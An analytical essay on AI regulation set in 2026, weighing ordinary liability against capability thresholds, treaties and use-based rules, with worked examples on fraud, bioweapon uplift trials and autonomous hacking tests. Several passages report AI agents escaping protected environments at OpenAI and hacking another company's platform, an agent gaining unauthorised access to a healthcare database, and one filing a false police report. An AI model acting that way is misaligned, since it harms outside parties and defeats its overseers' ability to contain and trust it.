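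They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce for AI. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to track. The techniques for building AI are public and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would have to keep tightening its controls to achieve the same effect. Concentrating AI in a few companies also creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread rapidly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could likewise affect every product built on it.

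They also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Beliefs about the chance of an AI catastrophe are controversial in this way. Estimates vary by orders of magnitude because there are no past cases to count and no reliable model to calculate from. This is a serious argument against sweeping bans, but if the pessimists are right, a government that waits for agreement exposes everyone to the danger, including people who reasonably rejected the optimists' beliefs.

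In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't yet happened, restricts companies instead of the people who misuse their tools, and bypasses the normal democratic process. They are fairly relaxed about the milder ones. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time, if governments do it well. This puts them closer to OpenAI's 2026 blueprint than their opposition to licensing suggests, although OpenAI would make the tests compulsory.

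Their position is also conditional. In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, in the subtitle of an essay, that no capability threshold would lead to sudden impacts. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July, said the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, had likewise described AI as mostly a normal technology before the possible arrival of strong artificial general intelligence. They wrote that piece with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon.

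So the view is more conditional than "ordinary law at every level of capability" suggests. A government that adopted it would still need to recognise when the discontinuity had arrived, much as it would need to recognise a threshold. Narayanan does not expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work, and he told his audience that he wasn't very worried about self-improving AI. But OpenAI had reported early signs of it a month before he spoke.

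### Open-weight models after Claude Mythos

The dispute over resilience became more concrete in 2026, when the US government imposed and then revoked export controls on two Anthropic models: Claude Mythos, which had unusually strong hacking abilities, and Fable. OODA Loop's *Why Blocking AI Models Won't Stop the Cyber Threats They Create* argues that such controls can only be temporary because other developers soon catch up, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies and draw money away from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

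Intelligence agencies have partly accepted the premise. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict these AI abilities to well-meaning users.

The newsletter Interconnects usually defends open models, but its article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* concedes that an open model as capable as Mythos is a more nuanced case than earlier scares. The alleged dangers of GPT-4 were largely hypothetical, especially in biology, whereas weaknesses in computer networks are plain to see. The article also says the best open models keep up with closed models on prominent tests but work less reliably in varied situations. If so, a restriction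 provides more time than the test scores suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most, which could still be long enough to patch important software.

### How ordinary law has handled chatbots

Lawsuits over chatbots give some evidence of how ordinary law performs. An early question is whether Section 230 protects a company whose model writes the text itself. The developer would have to argue that the model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program which composes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content. Altman told the Senate that May that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework. If courts decide that Section 230 doesn't protect chatbot companies, ordinary law will expose them to more liability than social media companies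 faced.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* could have tested this, but the defendants did not rely on Section 230. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on free speech grounds. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

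The ruling came almost 15 months after Setzer's death and established only that Garcia could continue her lawsuit. In January 2026, nearly two years after the death, Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families without disclosing the terms. The case therefore produced no verdict and no appeal court ruling that would bind other courts. It probably did help to change the product. In November 2025, with lawsuits pending and regulators asking questions, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A rule requiring this restriction from launch might have protected Setzer, but it would have had nothing to do with frontier capability.

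Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs and potential liabilities from litigation, so the lawsuits were one cause among several. The company said it would keep operating while it looked for a buyer.

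The bankruptcy also shows how little may be left for victims. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, against an opening bid of $20 million. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are usually paid before people with unsettled injury claims, who share what remains with other creditors. Garcia had a second defendant, Google, that could afford to pay, but families who sue only a small company do not.

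The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has moved faster. Its plan to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency demanded documents from both companies about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, less than three weeks after Axios reported that their unreleased models had hacked websites. It told Anthropic executives to testify on 26 October (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These demands gather evidence for a possible lawsuit and do not themselves punish anyone, but Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

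The FTC needed no new statute or capability threshold, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But its authority here covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and the owner of a hacked website may never have been a customer of the company whose model broke in. The agency could argue instead that the company misled its customers about its safeguards, an approach its request for marketing material suggests. That would punish the false statement but address the hacking only indirectly. On the day of the subpoenas, almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a similar theory, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

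### When damage exceeds the defendant's assets

All these cases concern harms that a court can examine afterwards, one victim or one incident at a time. The main objection to relying on liability is that it breaks down when the damage is irreversible or far greater than the defendant can pay. No court can reverse a pandemic, and a bankrupt company pays the same whether it owes a billion dollars or a trillion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It weakens the law before any accident, because a company that can't pay for the whole loss has too little reason to prevent it:

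expected payment = chance of disaster × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Suppose a company has assets of $200 million, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, but the company can lose only its $200 million, so its own expected payment is $200,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would save society $10 million a year but save the company only $100,000. A company that looked only at its own costs would not buy it, even if courts worked perfectly and always found the right defendant.

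Causation can also be hard to prove in real courts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list this uncertainty among the limits of liability, and they cite social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the platforms caused. They also consider whether a careless company might be powerful enough to "take down civilization with it" before going out of business. They answer that such concentrated power is a bigger problem than the accident, and that governments should prevent it by spreading AI among many developers. That would help if the danger came from dependence on one company, but it would do nothing about a small developer that could cause a very large loss, and the judgment-proof problem gets worse as companies get smaller.

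Compulsory insurance is one reply. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $20 billion, a fair premium would be $20 million a year, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The $2 million safeguard would cut the premium by $10 million, so the company would now buy the safeguard. But insurers price risks from past losses, and there has never been an AI catastrophe. The United States solved a similar problem for nuclear power by requiring operators to buy private insurance, sharing larger losses among the whole industry and capping total liability. Somebody would also have to decide which developers need a $20 billion policy, since a student who adapts a small model does not. If that decision depended on what a model can do, the rule would be a capability threshold.

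Another response is to build resilience, so that a disaster does less damage. If better defences cut the possible damage from $20 billion to $2 billion, the expected damage falls to $2 million a year. The safeguard would then save society only $1 million, less than it costs, so the company would be right not to buy it. Liability would still cover only a tenth of the loss, but the shortfall would matter much less.

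Supporters of open access add that restrictions can increase the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better than unaided people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. Software makers use them to repair their own products, and their knowledge of those products gives them an advantage over outsiders. If governments had restricted fuzzers, the people defending software might have been hurt the most. Kapoor and Narayanan fear the same for AI, because hospitals and small businesses obey rules that criminals ignore.

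The comparison has limits, because a fuzzer finds flaws but doesn't plan and carry out attacks. The authors also acknowledge that the early internet went through a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. Brockman's "defenders window" would help, because it restricts a model while still letting people who need it to repair their software use it.

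Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help against any bioterrorist, with or without AI. But legislators have to pass and fund them, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has so far invested little in resilience. If that doesn't improve, they expect the government to be forced into the kind of restrictions they oppose.

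## The case for stricter rules on today's systems

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary law can cope with AI unless progress becomes discontinuous. Others think the law is already failing, but they disagree about why. Some AI developers and safety researchers fear that the most capable models have, or could gain without warning, abilities that people could misuse to do harm no court could remedy. Other critics are more concerned with the harm AI is already doing through biased hiring software, surveillance and chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves. They object that a threshold designed around future disasters would exempt these harms, and they want legal duties to depend on what people use a system for.

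### Abilities that appear without warning

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 co-authors, four of them affiliated with OpenAI, argued that regulators should assume the next generation of models could have severely dangerous abilities. Anderljung and his co-authors didn't think GPT-4 or its rivals had such abilities yet, but they saw no reliable way to predict which model would have them first. The paper therefore defines a frontier model as any highly capable general-purpose model that could have these abilities, whether or not a test has found them. This puts the threshold roughly at the best model of the day, so by this reasoning the leading models of 2026 all need stricter rules.

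Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why waiting for harm before regulating would work badly. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, because a developer trains a model to predict text and doesn't choose its skills one by one. Testers find only the skills they think to look for, and users may later bring out others with better prompts or extra software. Second, misuse is hard to prevent once the public has access. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but people keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Third, models spread when a developer publishes the weights, a thief copies them or a competitor builds something similar.

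Any one of these problems might be manageable on its own. For example, if a company discovered a dangerous ability in a model that only it could run, it could switch the model off. The worst case is that a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people download them, and months later somebody discovers that the model can help make a pathogen.

Anderljung and colleagues would therefore place most duties before release. A developer would test for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine the model, and follow set rules for how widely to release it based on the results. The developer would repeat the assessment if new information emerged. They also wanted developers to avoid large jumps in ability from one model to the next.

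The weak point is the word "could", because any new model could be dangerous in some way that nobody has tested. The paper acknowledges that its definition isn't precise enough for a law. Its approach would have covered the leading models of 2024, none of which caused a catastrophe. That doesn't settle whether the rules are worthwhile, since fire inspections are worth having even in years without a fire. But it does mean that the argument supports light precautions, such as testing, much better than burdensome ones, such as a ban.

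### Anthropic's aviation model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the danger is now real. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so Anthropic supported laws that mainly required companies to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. He now wants binding rules, and his main evidence is the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks biological risks may soon follow, and then perhaps serious risks from AI systems acting on their own.

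Amodei would model the rules on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has to approve the design of an airliner before it can carry passengers, and can ground a fleet if a fault emerges later, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Amodei wants the government to have similar power to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails safety tests, a power OpenAI's blueprint did not give its evaluator.

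Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal, covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^25 in about 29 days. A university that borrowed such a cluster would be exempt unless it met one of the financial tests.

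Developers above these thresholds would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly bring in an independent evaluator, who could publicly disagree with the company's conclusions.

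Anthropic is more tentative than Amodei about the power to block models. It suggests that legislators could let an agency fine a company, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. But they could also require the agency to win a lawsuit first, and could let it act only on specific failures, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than on its own view of the danger. Anthropic suggests that governments could start with even lighter enforcement, so a legislature could adopt most of the proposal and end up with an agency much weaker than the FAA.

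The comparison with aviation is fair in some respects. Few companies make large airliners or frontier models, and the public can't inspect either product. But the FAA applies standards that engineers have refined over decades of crash investigations, while Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist for AI. A grounding order also works because the authorities know where the aircraft are, whereas nobody can trace every copy of an open-weight model.

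A safety check at release may also come too late. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI didn't discover this until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five AI companies. Unlike an airliner still in the factory, a model can harm outsiders while its developer is testing it. Anthropic's proposal would address part of this problem by requiring the risk reports to cover models in internal use that are substantially riskier than the public ones.

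### Proposals for an international halt

A more drastic response is to stop developers from training dangerous models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the upper limit in about three days.

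Several 2025 models already exceed this limit, including the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. The treaty would freeze development but let people keep using existing systems such as ChatGPT.

Scher and colleagues oppose waiting for clearer signs of danger. They argue that nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and that preventing a dangerous model is much easier than controlling one that already exists. To prevent large training runs, inspectors have to find and watch large groups of AI chips. Once a dangerous model exists, they also have to control everyone who might run it.

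A limit on compute wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but consider it necessary.

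They accept that a halt would sacrifice useful inventions, impose costs on industry and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also admit that the political will doesn't exist. They think a halt would still be justified because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

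The case for a treaty depends heavily on such numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound way to calculate them, and this objection matters more for a treaty than for safety tests because a treaty would impose much greater burdens. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate much of AI research, since controlling the training of new models would no longer be enough after that. The treaty may already be late by that standard, because OpenAI reported early signs of such automation in June 2026.

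The idea of a halt has support outside the institute. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI. Companies would also face strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Weaker or more specialised systems would get lighter oversight. Aguirre agrees with OpenAI that rules should come in tiers, but he also wants an upper limit on systems in the top tier.

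### Harms that a capability threshold leaves out

These proposals would do little for someone whose job application a mediocre program had unfairly rejected. In April 2023, a month before OpenAI's post, researchers led by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI from its planned AI Act. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) cites harms that researchers had already demonstrated. Models had produced hate speech against minorities and repeated phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. Developers can collect images through mass surveillance or by scraping photographs without consent, and a facial recognition tool built on those images may misidentify suspects from a racial minority.

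Gebru and colleagues also wanted the law to cover ordinary statistical models, such as those that help allocate welfare benefits. Such a model would fall below any plausible capability threshold, but its mistakes could leave a family without an income.

Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in many countries, but people rejected by a biased program often can't tell that it discriminated against them. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a program invites 10% of the men and 7% of the women to interviews. Without the bias, 150 more women would get an interview. But the program rejects 4,650 women, and none of them can know whether she is one of the 150. Only someone who can see all 10,000 results will notice the pattern. Unlike in the judgment-proof problem, the employer could easily afford to pay compensation, but nobody knows to ask for it. A duty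 to test the program before using it and to keep records would help.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties of this kind. It classifies most high-risk systems by their purpose, such as screening job applications or assessing people's creditworthiness. Companies that supply such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act also bans some practices, including indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases. These rules apply however capable the system is.

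A general-purpose model has no single purpose to classify. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Under the European Commission's original draft, the developer of a general-purpose model would have had few duties, and a company that turned the model into a CV screener would have had to comply instead. National governments proposed to include developers, but would have exempted those whose instructions excluded every high-risk use and who had no good reason to expect misuse.

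Gebru and colleagues rejected both versions. A small company that buys access to a model usually can't see its training data or correct its biases, but the developer can. They therefore wanted duties on developers as well as on the companies that apply their models. They thought some risks could not be fixed in the application, nearly the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety isn't a property of the model. The final Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models above a compute threshold.

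### Lawsuits that combine the two arguments

In 2026, some consumer and child-safety groups went to court over catastrophic risk, though such groups might be expected to focus on present harms. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The headline of Public Citizen's press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks.

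The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or enjoyment of its property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled on the case by 13 November.

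In their lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs ask a judge to use ordinary law to impose a freeze on development, one of the strictest rules anyone has proposed. Their best evidence is of events that have already happened: the July escape, an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and another that gave a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a court could respond to such incidents by ordering better containment. To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs need to show a danger of something much worse, and for that they rely heavily on executives' warnings. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements show that the executives are worried, or at least say they are, but not that their estimates are accurate.

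The complaint also cites Anthropic's warning to investors, given that week, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is true, compulsory insurance can't fully solve the judgment-proof problem.

State governments that sued over harm to children are also asking courts to limit AI development. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that ChatGPT gave information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. In September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight states sued the company in October, seeking penalties for similar harms and an order barring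 it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

The states' request about self-improvement is a poor remedy for the injuries. A chatbot can encourage a teenager's self-harm without being able to improve itself, and the order they seek would leave the existing chatbot on sale. Age limits or restrictions on certain conversations would address the harm more directly. Florida's request makes more sense, because outside overseers could check a new model for dangers to children as well as for hacking ability.

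### Rules on models and rules on uses

People who fear catastrophe mostly want rules on models, while critics of present harms want at least some rules on applications. A CV screener built on a small model would be high-risk under the EU's rules but fall outside Anthropic's proposal. An unreleased model that can hack a bank has no application yet, so a rule about uses might not apply to it until too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* leaves some room for both kinds of rules by excluding specialised systems, even dangerous ones, from its definition of frontier AI. Researchers once used a drug-discovery program to find more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, and Anderljung and his co-authors thought targeted laws would suit such programs better.

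People also disagree about how strict the rules on applications should be. Amodei worries more that regulators will delay useful applications than that they will miss dangers. Drug approval takes seven to eight years, and he wants agencies to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. Someone who has watched a hospital or employer rely on a faulty algorithm might want more checks on AI in such settings.

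Supporters of a high threshold reply that strict rules on everything would dilute attention. OpenAI made this point in 2023, and Amodei offers some evidence for it from Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. He writes that when a company commits to a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while major risks turn out to be missing from the list. But that policy dealt only with severe risks, so his example is mainly a warning about fixing the details too early, which a narrow law could also do.

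Dilution is a serious problem if one agency has to do everything, but less so if an employment regulator checks hiring software and a different body tests whether frontier models could help someone misuse pathogens, since the two jobs need different experts. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung et al., supports this kind of division. It describes frontier regulation as one part of a broader set of policies and says governments should urgently address the risks of current systems too.

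Whether the two kinds of rule can coexist in the United States depends partly on which state laws a federal law overrides. A federal law on catastrophic risk that overrode all state regulation of AI could remove protections against biased software or harmful chatbots without replacing them. Anthropic supports overriding state law only on specific matters, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the ones Anthropic proposes. Under its proposal, people could still sue under state law, and a company could be held liable even if it had complied with the federal rules.

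Legislators' time and political support may be harder to divide than regulators' work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A legislature with the votes for only one AI bill may still have to choose between regulating frontier AI labs and regulating hiring software.

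## How the risks of current systems compare with earlier internet technologies

How strict the rules for today's AI should be depends largely on how much more harm people can do with it than without it. OpenAI's founders wrote in May 2023 that the risks of existing systems "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies", but they didn't say how to check this. Any comparison has to assess each risk separately, because an AI system may be no worse than email for fraud but much worse for hacking. It also has to specify which AI system is being compared, because GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, is far more capable than GPT-4.

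### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a method. They wrote about open-weight models, but their method works for any AI system. It centres on marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model, once defences have adapted − expected harm with existing tools and defences

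The method has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then estimates how much of this harm happens without the model and how well society already defends against it. The fourth step is to look for evidence that the model makes things worse. Finally, the analyst asks how easily defenders could respond and states which assumptions might be wrong.

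Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of AI misuse and found six incomplete. None of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the danger to society, though that doesn't make them wrong. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

A risk can be "commensurate" with the internet's and still add a lot of harm. Suppose online fraud costs $10 billion a year and AI adds another $10 billion. AI fraud would be comparable in size to the older kind, but the total would have doubled. Testing OpenAI's claim therefore requires checking whether AI adds no more harm than email, search engines or social media did when they were new, and whether the defences people built for those technologies, such as spam filters, police work and lawsuits, can cope with the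 added harm.

Whether a model adds much risk also depends on the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial against an appropriate baseline. The previous model is a poor baseline because small increases compound. If five successive models each raise a risk by 20%, every developer can truthfully call its own addition modest, but the risk ends up about 2.5 times as high (1.2^5 ≈ 2.49). Testing OpenAI's claim therefore requires a comparison with the world without these models.

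Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't determine whether a developer should release a model. They also acknowledge that it can't account for risks nobody has thought of, which matters when people disagree mostly about unprecedented disasters.

### AI-written fraud as an example

Fraudsters with few technical skills were emailing people while pretending to be their bank long before ChatGPT. Email made it almost free to message a stranger, and search engines and social media made it easy to find out where that stranger works. Existing defences include spam filters, browser warnings, banks' checks on unusual payments and the criminal law.

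A language model makes the writing cheaper and better. A rough formula shows how much that is worth to the fraudster:

losses = messages sent × share that get past filters × share of recipients deceived × average loss

Suppose a fraudster sends a million clumsy emails and filters stop 99% of them. Of the 10,000 people who receive one, one in 1,000 falls for it and loses $2,000, for a total of $20,000. If a model's better writing doubles the share of people deceived, the loss rises to $40,000. The model's marginal contribution is $20,000, though a headline about "AI fraud" would probably give the full $40,000. If email providers then improve their filters to stop 99.5%, the loss falls back to $20,000 and the marginal risk is zero.

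Personalised fraud is more worrying. Someone who spends half an hour researching and writing each message can send 16 in an eight-hour day, and a model removes that limit. Losses could rise a lot if time was the main constraint. If the hard part is moving stolen money without getting caught, thousands of extra emails will add much less. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about disinformation, where maintaining fake accounts and getting past moderators probably costs far more than writing the posts.

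They also examined a 2023 study of AI-written phishing by Julian Hazell. It described the threat clearly but didn't analyse whether the messages could get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Showing that GPT-4 can write a convincing email therefore leaves most of the question open. The example above assumes that filters work equally well whoever wrote the message, which is reasonable where they check the sender and the links, but less so where they rely on bad spelling.

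### Biological weapons

The same method gives a less reassuring answer in biology, where the threat is that someone with little training makes a dangerous pathogen. Much of the relevant information was in libraries and on the internet before chatbots existed, and Kapoor and colleagues doubted that information was the main obstacle. Researchers have tested whether AI models give people more help than the internet alone by running uplift trials, in which one group uses an AI model and the internet and another uses only the internet.

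Two early trials found little evidence that language models add to the risk already posed by the internet. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups.

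OpenAI ran a larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (Patwardhan et al., 2024). Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

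That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because each of the four groups had only 25 people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 2.5 × √(2/25), or about 0.7 points. The observed gap would then have to be about 1.4 points to be statistically significant by the usual test. The trial could rule out GPT-4 turning students into experts, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

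By 2025 the results on written plans looked different. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a small trial in which people with only the internet averaged 25% on a planning task and people who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were necessary.

Turning a good plan into a weapon takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that tested this skill by putting 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is about four people against five, which is very weak evidence that either group was better. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. From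 the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Together, the trials suggest that 2025 models helped people much more with planning than with laboratory work. This is plausible because laboratory work requires manual skill, which a chatbot's explanation of a procedure can't provide. None of the trials tested models from late 2026, and results for mid-2025 models could now be badly out of date.

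Official assessments are mostly statements of uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September 2026, writing that the danger of AI helping to engineer pathogens was growing. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it deserves some weight because Pachocki can see models and test results that outsiders can't.

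A modest uplift matters more for deliberate pandemics than for fraud. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to cause a pandemic, each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and a pandemic would kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the toll rises to 1,400. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that an effect too small for a trial of 153 people to detect could still cause hundreds of extra deaths a year on average, which no spam filter or lawsuit could reverse.

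### Hacking

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. Attackers already had good programs for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the search with open models. Defenders could also use the same models to repair their own software. But the researchers stated that their rating assumed defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in the models would leave the balance between attack and defence roughly unchanged.

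The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since produced the best public evidence on that last assumption. It has models try to break into simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack systems of that kind on its own once given network access.

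AISI and its partners then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. They gave it stronger security and did not plant any route for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

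| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it has a high success rate on this one network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in all twelve less than one time in 20 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The result is weaker evidence about real companies, because the test differed from a real attack in at least three ways.

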